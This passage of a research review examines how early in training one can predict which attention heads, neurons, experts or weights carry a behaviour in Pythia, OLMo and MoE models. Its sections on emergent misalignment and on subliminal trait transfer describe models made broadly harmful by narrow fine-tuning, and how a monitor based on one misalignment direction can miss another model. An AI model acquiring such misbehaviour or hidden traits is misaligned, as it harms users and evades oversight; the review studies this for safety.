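At step 2,000, with 1.4% of training done, the model already chose the right verb for both sentences in 99% of the test pairs, but the head that would lead at the end was not yet among the top five. Picking the highest-scoring head would have been wrong at every checkpoint up to step 8,000. Looking at the trend would have worked a little sooner, since between steps 5,000 and 8,000 the layer-13 head's score nearly doubled while the scores of both competing heads fell. However, that trend is easy to see in hindsight, and it comes from one run.

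None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training. The top head alone was the same at both points in four of the ten Pythia-410M runs. A random guess among the 128 heads in the layers containing the final top heads would be right less than 1% of the time, so the early checkpoint does help predict the final top head.

The leader's score at step 2,000 may also indicate whether it will keep its place. In six of the eleven models the leader scored above 65%, and four of those six kept their place. In the other five the leader scored below 60%, and none kept its place. If the four lasting leaders were distributed at random among the eleven models, all four would be in the higher-scoring group about 5% of the time. However, the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new runs. One of the two high-scoring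 leaders that lost their place had scored 94%, in a run whose loss spiked late in training.

### Neurons stay while the head changes

The set of neurons that process the subject's number changed much less. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position by an estimate of their effect and counted how many top-ranked neurons were needed to reach 50% on both tests. In Pythia-1B the count fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then ended at 31. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still on the list at the end. So the 42 neurons identified at step 8,000, out of about 131,000 in the model and with under 6% of training done, included at least 18 of the final 31.

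The important neurons stayed the same during training, but the head they worked through changed. To find out which head a neuron feeds, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's output, then did so again while holding a head's input from that position fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared the second time must have travelled through that head. Early in training, most of the important neurons worked through layer 15, head 7, but by the end most worked through layer 13, head 7. A forecast could therefore identify the right neurons but the wrong head in the same run.

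The list of neurons a run relies on can change almost completely even after it has settled. Two of the Pythia-410M runs had loss spikes after their lists had shrunk to a few dozen neurons or fewer. None of the 12 neurons that one run relied on at step 50,000 remained on its final list, and only 1 of 35 remained in the other run. The spike did not damage the first run's agreement behaviour, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed that the neurons had changed.

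In Pythia-1B the computation became concentrated in one head. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found that the computation for a different task spread across more heads in a run of Pythia-160M. The task, indirect-object identification, is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a test similar to the sufficiency test, they run the model on a second prompt that repeats the other name, insert the outputs of one or more heads from that run at the last position of the first prompt, and count how often the model then prefers the second prompt's answer.

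From step 20,000 to the end of that run, the model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. Meanwhile, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set of heads found to reach 90% grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times along the way.

Some apparent turnover in studies of this kind may be measurement noise. He, Wu and colleagues avoid most of it by using the same 1,000 pairs of prompts at every checkpoint. To check the effect of smaller samples, they tested the claim that one head fewer would be enough, which was false for every set of heads their search had proposed. Estimates from 100 prompts supported this false claim 12% of the time, and 38% of the time when the true success rate was within two percentage points of the threshold. Two lists of important heads, each made from 100 prompts, could therefore easily differ even if the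 model had not changed.

### Heads that matter before their pattern appears

Measuring a head's effect takes many runs of the model with that head altered, so it would be easier to look only at where the head attends. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested whether attention patterns can stand in for effects during training, and found cases where a head had the attention pattern without the effect and cases where it had the effect without the pattern.

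Xu sorts the heads of the finished model by where they attend, for instance to the previous token or to the first token of the text. Xu then measures the same heads' selectivity and effect at an earlier checkpoint. Selectivity is their attention to that position divided by their attention to random positions, and 30 is the threshold for calling the pattern present. To measure the effect, Xu sets the heads' outputs to zero and compares the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same number of heads.

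| Model and checkpoint | Heads | Selectivity | Effect of removing them, compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | future first-token heads | 0.6 | accuracy 6.1 standard deviations lower |
| Pythia-1B, step 512 | future previous-token heads | 74 | loss 5.4 standard deviations lower (an improvement), accuracy hardly changed |

In OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the heads that later became first-token heads showed no special attention to the first token at step 1,000, yet the model already depended on them. In Pythia-1B, the previous-token heads had a sharp pattern at step 512, but the model predicted slightly better without them.

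The first result should be read with caution because removing the OLMo heads hurt accuracy but barely changed the loss relative to the random removals (0.4 standard deviations), and a standard deviation estimated from five random sets is rough. "Mattering" here means that removing the heads makes general text prediction worse, so the heads may have had a different function at step 1,000 and only later acquired the one they are named for. The same pattern of results does appear in two other models, including Pythia-1B at step 1,000, where the future first-token heads had a selectivity of 3.1 and removing them hurt performance on every measure.

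Xu's experiment shows that information about a head's importance can exist before its attention pattern does. But Xu chose these heads by their final role, which nobody knows at step 1,000, so someone making a prediction without the finished model would have to test all the heads to find that information.

### What becomes of declining induction heads

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), another paper by Xu, applied an attention test to every head at up to ten checkpoints, so that it would also detect heads that later lost their role. The models were Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router in each layer sends every token to 8 of 64 parallel subnetworks, called experts, so each token uses only about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion weights. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, on sequences of random tokens containing a repeat, it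 paid at least 50 times as much attention to the token to be copied as to other positions.

This test found about two thirds of the final induction heads when only 0.3% to 2% of training was done. That figure doesn't account for the heads that passed early but later dropped out. The first heads to pass the test in each model had a Jaccard overlap of 0.29 to 0.33 with the final set. These sets contain only a handful of heads, so adding or removing one changes the overlap considerably. In OLMo 1B, the low overlap came entirely from heads that joined late. But in OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint lost the pattern completely, and their selectivity fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

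Xu then removed the declining heads to test whether the model still needed them, and found that this depended on what each head had turned into. Some had become attention sinks, which send most of their attention to the first token whatever the text. Removing the three Pythia-1B heads that became sinks lowered accuracy on the repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the heads first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training.

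Others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its own earlier occurrence, one position before the token an induction head would copy. Both of OLMoE's former leaders were among them, and removing just one from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, when the model gets only about 4% to 5% of these sequences right. Xu's explanation is that the head moved from one step of induction to another, since induction includes finding the earlier occurrence. In support of this, removing a head that had attended to duplicates throughout training but never passed the induction test lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

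A head can drop off a list based on attention patterns and still contribute to the behaviour. The evidence for the duplicate-token path comes from one model, and each of the three models was trained only once. Xu expects different heads to decline in other runs.

No head that became an attention sink stopped being one, and the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia-1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. We can therefore identify some of the final sinks from an early checkpoint with near certainty. But this prediction is easy, since 202 of OLMo 1B's 256 heads end up as sinks and guessing "sink" for every head would be right 79% of the time.

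### The same job in separate runs

A single run can't show whether another run would divide the work among its heads in the same way. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small transformer designs with 2 to 12 layers, most of them 50 times and the 12-layer ones 5 times, with new random starting weights each time. They recorded where every head attended on 100 prompts. They then compared each head's attention with that of every head in the same layer of another run, kept the highest cosine similarity, and averaged these highest scores over all the other runs. The score doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, because a head can match any head in its layer.

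Heads in the first and last layers usually had close counterparts, unlike heads in the middle layers. In one 8-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the best and worst layers was wider in deeper models. In later layers, removing heads without good counterparts tended to hurt the model most, though the correlations were small and noisy.

A score of 0.70 is less similar than it sounds. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even unrelated heads overlap. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. For a prompt of n tokens, the cosine similarity of their attention is

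√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.54 for 10 and 0.30 for 50. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises the score further. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that fall probably comes from this shrinking baseline.

The comparison between optimizers is more informative because it uses the same measure for both. Training with AdamW instead of Adam made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which stops the weights from growing. They also report that the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers, was more alike across runs than the heads were. They measured it differently, ignoring rotations, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still,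 it would make sense for a layer to pass on similar information in each run even if different heads supplied it.

He, Wu and colleagues compared heads in finished models by their effect on the output rather than by their attention patterns. They used ten runs of Pythia-160M with different starting weights and data orders, all of which answered 91% to 99% of the indirect-object prompts correctly. In one run, swapping the output of a single head switched the model to the other prompt's answer 99.4% of the time. In another, the most effective of the 144 heads did so 23.6% of the time. Switching the answer 90% of the time took one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

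This is harder to predict than a job that moves from one head to another. A rule that names one head per run could be right in two of these ten runs and at best partly right in the others, however good its information about the starting weights. A successful rule would also have to predict how many heads will share the work, which depends on the task as well. The search found sets of two to four heads for subject-verb agreement and for choosing between "he" and "she", but none smaller than twelve for induction.

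The number could depend on the starting weights, the data order or both, and Fittschen and colleagues' three runs from a shared random body don't show which.

### Routers settle earlier

A router's decisions are easier to follow than a head's role, because they are explicit. At every layer it gives each expert a score for the current token and sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. Router saturation measures how far these decisions already match the final ones:

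saturation at step t = average over tokens of (number of experts chosen both at step t and at the end) / k

If six of a token's eight experts at step t are also among its final eight, that token contributes 0.75. Two random sets of eight experts from 64 share one on average, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.125.

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) reported saturation of up to about 60% after 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the model's training, and up to about 80% after 40% of training. Later layers generally settled sooner, and the first layer was by far the slowest. In *FLAME-MoE*, Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025) found a similar pattern in an 18-layer model with 10.3 billion weights. Saturation rose steeply in the first few thousand steps, though these were a sizeable part of a run of only about 11,000. Most layers had passed 70% by the midpoint of training, and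 deeper layers again tended to settle faster.

In OLMoE, we can compare heads and experts within one model. After 20 billion training tokens, much of its routing to experts already matched the final routing, but the two heads that were then strongest at induction later lost the induction pattern.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, looked more closely at the start of training, in models with 80 million active weights. At checkpoints 200 steps apart, they recorded the top-scoring expert for each of 16,384 tokens and measured the share of tokens whose top expert had not changed since the previous checkpoint. The share was at chance, about 1 in 64, at step 200 and reached 60% by step 400, a tenth of the way through training. It stayed above 90% for the second half of training and finished above 95%. Repeating the training data more often generally made routing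 even more stable late in training.

These figures compare neighbouring checkpoints, so they do not measure saturation, and small changes from one checkpoint to the next can add up. If an independent 5% of tokens switched to a new expert at every checkpoint and never switched back, only about 60% would still have their original expert after ten checkpoints. High agreement between neighbouring checkpoints is therefore weaker support for an early forecast than high agreement with the final model.

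Even when routing is stable, an expert may still change what it does with the tokens it receives. Kang and colleagues took the two tokens that each expert handled most consistently at the end of training and measured how consistently it had handled them earlier. The scores rose through training for all the experts they examined. Some rise was likely because they chose the tokens by their final scores, so the results can't show very precisely when the experts specialized.

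Jha and colleagues measured how much each expert contributes by switching it off in the finished model and recording how much the loss rose. Training on data repeated 32 times instead of fresh data multiplied this rise by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the rise smaller. It also made routing slightly less stable in models trained on data repeated 64 times, but they suspect that overfitting depends mainly on what each expert learns.

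Saturation is good evidence that an early checkpoint can predict the final routing. It can't show whether the starting weights decide which expert gets which tokens, because both checkpoints come from one run, with one set of starting weights and one data order. Two runs from the same starting weights could each saturate early and still send a given token to different experts.

At step 200, tokens' top-scoring experts matched those in the previous checkpoint, the untrained network, only about as often as expected by chance. The simplest forecast, running the untrained router and reading off its choices, therefore fails. A rule that used the router's and experts' weights in some other way might still work, as one did for Wang's eight neurons with identical outputs.

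## Behaviours learned after pretraining

Pretraining, the long first training run on general text, gives a language model's heads and experts their initial roles. Developers then train the model further to add other behaviours, such as following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it usually writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

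It should be easier to predict where a behaviour will form after pretraining than during it, because the units are no longer interchangeable when training begins. Every fine-tuning run of a given model starts from the same pretrained weights, so "head 7 of layer 13" is the same head in each run. A head that already does related work may also have a large advantage over the others. Pretrained networks often tolerate small disturbances that would lead an untrained network to a different solution, and Fittschen and colleagues' donor models kept their induction heads through a second round of training. Data order and numerical noise can still affect where the behaviour forms.

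### A small share of the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten public models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The models included Tulu (8 and 70 billion weights), DeepSeek-R1-Zero and versions of Llama and Mistral, and their developers had used seven RL methods. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

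To see whether RL changes the same weights each time, Mukherjee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Tulu model twice with different seeds. Both runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they differed only in data order and other random choices during training. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. Of the weights that did not change in one run, 23% changed in the other. The overlap also stayed well above chance when the data and the RL method differed.

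This predicts moderately well which weights will change, but it is little help in predicting which units will be affected. The changes were spread almost evenly over the layers and over the weight matrices within them, except that the normalization layers hardly changed. If RL changes 20% of the weights in every matrix, each neuron with 4,096 incoming weights will have about 800 that changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated RL, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting model was at least as accurate as the original and had nearly the same weights. As with lottery tickets, though, they needed a finished training run to identify these weights.

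### What rounding hides

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update smaller than about 0.00006 is rounded away. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for RL, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.000003 per step. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.0005 can change in one step.

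*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect in five models. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. If the software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, small updates can add up in that copy until the bfloat16 value changes. Without it, rounding discards them at every step. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) found that training a small model without the copy froze its largest weights, which made up 36% to 99% of the total, depending on the learning rate.

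The small share of changed weights is therefore partly due to the number format. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate so that fewer updates would be lost to rounding, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The share of weights that count as changed also depends on how large a change has to be to count. *What Broke & Why* (2026) disputes the idea of a small trained subnetwork, because neither of its two RL runs moved any weight by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights. *PRISM* (2026) reports that RL changed about 5% of the weights by more than 1% of their own size. The two results are compatible, because a weight close to zero can change by 1% of its own size while hardly moving. In *PRISM*, the changed share grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960, so a list of changed weights made at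 step 20 would have missed most of the weights on the final list.

Rounding could also explain some of the overlap between seeds. Both runs start with the same small weights, and updates to small weights are less likely to be rounded away. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that RL changes small weights more often than expected by chance.

Small weight changes can still have large effects. Shiromani examined models trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. DPO had moved the weights by only about 0.01% to 0.1% of their overall size, but these changes affected the models' predictions between 378 and 22,570 times as much as random changes of the same size. So how far a unit's weights move is a poor guide to how much the unit contributes to the new behaviour.

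### How far the pretrained weights steer RL

Zhu and colleagues argue that RL tends to change certain weights more than others, and that rounding exaggerates this tendency. They compared five public RL models that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and methods. In the one layer for which they give figures, the sets of changed weights had average Jaccard overlaps of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes in the attention matrices because some heads, and some parts of heads, changed more than others. In one run, the same peaks were visible at steps 240, 720 and 1,200, so an early checkpoint gives some indication of which heads RL will change most.

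To test whether the pretrained weights cause this pattern, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers without changing what the model computes. They rotated the coordinates through which the heads pass on information, and in one layer they also reordered the heads. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rewritten layers but stayed high in the others. The pattern therefore depends on the particular pretrained weights rather than on fixed positions in the architecture. The swapping argument predicts this result for the reordered heads, since RL should change the same heads in their new positions.

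Zhu and colleagues selected useful weights before RL began. They froze the large weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest patterns and trained the remaining 70% or so. This run stayed close to one that trained all the weights and reached similar accuracy, whereas training only the dominant half of the weights worked worst. The prediction is coarse because it excludes less than a third of the weights.

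RL can also work without changing the weights it usually changes. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of the weights in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, using a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. They tried 20 random selections with almost no weights in common, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Performance collapsed only when they trained less than about 0.01% of the weights. They suggest that only a few dozen independent directions of change matter for the task, and that almost any large enough set of weights can produce them.

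Two runs that change the same weights may change them in unrelated ways. If one run changes four weights by +1, +1, +1 and +1, and another changes them by +1, −1, +1 and −1, the cosine similarity of the changes is zero. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of RL models trained from the same pretrained model and found similarities close to zero between the weight changes in nearly every layer. With millions of weights, however, even a cosine of 0.01 would be far above chance, so the changes may still have a small part in common.

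### One direction, possibly many heads

Researchers have to measure what units do to find the ones behind a behaviour. They have done this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

Researchers often describe this change as a direction in the residual stream:

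direction = average vector for misaligned answers − average vector for aligned answers

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed misalignment directions for models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets and found that the cosine similarities between them were mostly above 0.8. Separate fine-tuning runs thus seemed to converge on one direction.

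Li and colleagues found that this convergence depends on the format of the training data. They compared datasets of harmful advice, odd aesthetic preferences and insecure computer code, and also rewrote some of the advice and preferences as code:

| Pretrained model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
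| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

Removing a medical-advice model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. So a monitor built around one model's direction could fail on another model, even if both started from the same pretrained weights.

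Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues could predict which questions would bring out the misbehaviour. They measured how far each question's internal representation in the original model lay from the average of the training data. Closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the typical result because it uses the best layer for each combination, though many other layers gave similar results. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted alignment scores from the original model's internal activity. These forecasts are about the model's behaviour and don't identify which units will produce it.

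A shared direction doesn't imply shared units, because many units add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose misalignment shifts the stream by 2 along some direction. The measured direction would be the same whether one head supplied the whole shift or two other heads supplied 1 each.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights in three separate runs, one each on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the residual stream towards the misalignment direction.

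Three heads (heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18) were among the top five in all three models. All the top heads came from six layers, which contain 96 heads in total. If each model's top five were chosen at random from those 96, we would expect about 0.014 heads to be common to all three. The overlap between runs therefore extends to particular heads, not just layers.

These heads also affected behaviour. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated misaligned but coherent, before and after Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model:

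| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can put a behaviour in the same units more than once. Someone who had traced the financial model would have correctly predicted three of the medical model's top five heads. But the test was small, using nine prompts and 16 answers per prompt. All three runs used the same seed setting, so nobody knows whether the heads would recur with a different data order or different random starting values in the LoRA matrices. Haseeb and Tahir also scored all three models on the same pairs of answers, written by the medical model, which may have made the models' head rankings more alike. A head may also pass on a change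 that fine-tuning made in an earlier layer, so the important weight changes may lie outside the heads that carry the behaviour.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait through fine-tuning on data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A prompt tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, and the teacher continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trains only on these numbers. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and writes like a cat lover.

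Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that started from different random weights. As Tang and colleagues recount, they also gave a theoretical reason why a shared start should help, based on a single small training step. A simplified version goes as follows. The teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher acquires the trait through a small weight change d. Let J be the table that gives, for each output on the number data, how fast it changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

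s = η JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the two changes together gives

s · d = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

So the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, d. If the teacher acquired the trait by a gradient step, d is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and the student's step strengthens it too unless Jd is zero. This holds whatever the data are about.

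A hypothetical model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its trait score is 2w₁ + w₂, and its output on the number data is w₁ − w₂. The teacher's weights change by +0.2 and +0.1, which raises its trait score by 0.5 and its number output by 0.1. A student trained to match that output with a learning rate of 0.5 changes its weights by +0.05 and −0.05. This raises the student's trait score by 0.05, although it never trained on the trait. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

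In a real network, the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others, so a student with different weights has a different J. If the student's number output were w₂ − w₁, matching the same rise of 0.1 would lower its trait score by 0.05. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that the trait will transfer to such a student. It also covers only one small step and doesn't show that a transferred trait will be strong enough to notice.

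### Models that share only their random start

The argument requires the student and teacher to have the same weights when fine-tuning begins. Tang and colleagues tested a weaker link, between two models that started pretraining with the same random weights but trained on the data in different orders. The models' weights are far apart by the end of pretraining, so the one-step argument no longer applies directly.

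They fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, had them generate numbers, and trained students on those numbers. Control students trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table gives the share of students that put a higher probability on the animal than every control did, along with those students' median gain over their matched controls, in percentage points:

| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
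|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | the same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | pretraining text only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | neither | 37% | 2.5 |

The students came from a sweep over many training settings, so these shares are better for comparing rows than for estimating how often transfer happens in practice.

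In Pythia, having only the starting weights in common raised the share from 19% to 47%. Those models had each been pretrained for 143,000 steps, so the random starting weights can still have an effect after long pretraining. In OLMo, common starting weights gave no advantage. The OLMo models that had them were trained on different collections of text, which is a larger change than reshuffling the same text and may have erased the effect.

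Transfer was well above chance in every row, so it doesn't require shared starting weights in either family. It also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo.

Transfer can be weak even when teacher and student have identical weights. When Tang and colleagues took both from the same checkpoint, transfer through numbers was weak early in pretraining and rose sharply only later. Training on numbers from the 85,000-step checkpoint of Pythia-160M gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than it gave the 85,000-step checkpoint itself.

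Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in these frequencies. The lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia without LoRA, when they trained all the weights with plain SGD, which counts against the claim that subliminal learning is only a product of LoRA.

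The advantage of shared starting weights also depends on the training method. In another experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference transferred whether or not the models shared starting weights, and sharing them gave no consistent advantage. This method gives the student more direct information, because it learns from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the transfer.

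Tang and colleagues measured only the probability of the animal's name, so none of these experiments shows which units carry the preference. In the two-weight example, the student gained the trait while one of its weights moved the opposite way from the teacher's. A trait can also pass between models whose heads have no one-to-one match, as it did between Pythia-160M, with 144 heads, and Pythia-410M, with 384. Haseeb and Tahir's head-by-head test could help show whether sharing random starting weights also leads to shared units. One could apply it to a teacher and student that share only those weights, and compare the overlap in their top heads with that of a pair that shares nothing.

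## Assigning a function to chosen units

Researchers can only partly predict which units will carry a new behaviour, even when fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights. They can instead make the units unequal on purpose. Asymmetric networks have permanent differences between their neurons, so a neuron tends to take the same role in every run. This works well in small image classifiers but has so far helped less in transformers. Gradient routing lets examples of a chosen behaviour change only a chosen part of the network. Researchers have used it in language models of up to 32 billion weights, but it requires a way to recognise at least some examples of the behaviour during training.

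### Fixed weights that differ between neurons

Bürgin and colleagues write the weights of an asymmetric layer as

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

W holds the trained weights, which start from new random values in each run. F and D are tables of constants that stay the same in every run, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Where D is 0, the weight stays fixed at its value in F throughout training. Where D is 1 and F is 0, it is an ordinary trainable weight.

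In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron its own pattern of frozen weights. They proved that if the frozen weights are zero and no two neurons in a layer have the same pattern, no reordering of the neurons preserves the network's wiring. In practice, different patterns alone had little effect. They found it important to freeze weights at large random values, with a typical size of 1 in a network whose trained weights were around 0.03.

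### What a role costs each neuron

Bürgin and colleagues explain why the patterns alone can fail. They define a neuron's realization cost for a function as the smallest length its trained weights can have while it computes that function on the inputs the network receives. Weight decay favours small weights, and gradient descent alone also does so to some extent. A neuron should therefore learn the same function in every run if its realization cost for that function is much lower than the other neurons' costs.

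One of their examples has two neurons and four inputs, which depend on only two underlying quantities, s and t:

x = (s, εs, t, εt)

Neuron 1 can train its weights on the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 on the second and third. All other weights are frozen at zero. One neuron has to respond to s and the other to t. Neuron 1 receives s at full strength, so a weight of 1 is enough. Neuron 2 receives only εs, so it needs a weight of 1/ε to respond equally strongly. For t, the advantage is reversed. The table gives the sum of the squared weights for both ways of dividing the work:

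| ε | Neuron 1 responds to s, neuron 2 to t | Neuron 1 responds to t, neuron 2 to s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | impossible |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two neurons have different frozen weights in every row, so they are never exactly symmetric. But at ε = 1 each quantity appears twice at full strength, both neurons can use both quantities equally well, and neither way of dividing the quantities between them has an advantage. Real images resemble this case, because a neuron that can't use one pixel can often recover its value from correlated pixels.

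Bürgin and colleagues confirmed this with two random quantities copied into a list of 20 inputs. Each weight had a 15% chance of being trainable; otherwise it was frozen at zero. Separately trained networks had little or no loss barrier between them when the list held one copy of each quantity, but a high barrier when it held ten. A given neuron has a 15% chance of being able to read a given quantity in the first case and an 80% chance in the second, which lets many more neurons take over each other's roles.

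Large values in F help because they give each neuron a different function to start from. Suppose every weight has a fixed part and a trainable part, the fixed parts are (3, 0) for neuron 1 and (0, 3) for neuron 2, and the two roles require total weights of (4, 1) and (1, 4). If each neuron takes the nearer role, training has to add only (1, 1) to each, and the squares of the trainable parts sum to 4. If the neurons swap roles, the sum is 40. This benefit also depends on the data. If the two inputs are always equal, only the sum of a neuron's weights matters. The fixed parts sum to 3 for both neurons, so neither is closer to either role.

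In a wide layer, some neurons will have similar fixed weights by chance, especially if the data vary in only a few directions. For m neurons, randomly drawn F and data that vary in k directions, Bürgin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the smallest gap between two neurons' fixed parts. Apart from a constant, it is

√k × m^(−2/k)

They then trained networks with 64 neurons per layer on artificial data and measured how much training accuracy fell halfway between two separately trained networks, averaging over two pairs for each k:

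| Directions in which the data vary (k) | √k × 64^(−2/k) | Accuracy lost halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

### How consistent the roles are, and what they cost in accuracy

To test whether neurons keep their roles, Bürgin and colleagues added up the correlations between neurons in the same position in two trained networks. They compared this total with the highest total that permutation matching could achieve. When the frozen weights were zero, the total was about as low as when neurons were paired at random. When the frozen weights were large enough, it was close to the highest total, both in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and in ResNets trained on photographs.

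The agreement was high at every stage of training, which makes it weaker evidence. Two networks with the same large fixed weights have similar neurons before they learn anything, so some of the final agreement may come from F itself and not from training putting the same features in the same place in both networks.

Lim and colleagues measured the loss barrier at the midpoint between separately trained networks. For the asymmetric networks, both members of a pair had the same frozen weights:

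| Network and images | Ordinary networks | Ordinary networks after permutation matching | Asymmetric networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Without matching, the asymmetric networks did as well as or better than ordinary networks that had been matched. They also seem to lose little accuracy. In Bayesian networks, where each weight is a bell curve of possible values, an asymmetric ResNet-20 reached 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.0% and 56.8% for an ordinary one. But asymmetric networks can take longer to train, particularly when their settings make them very different from ordinary networks.

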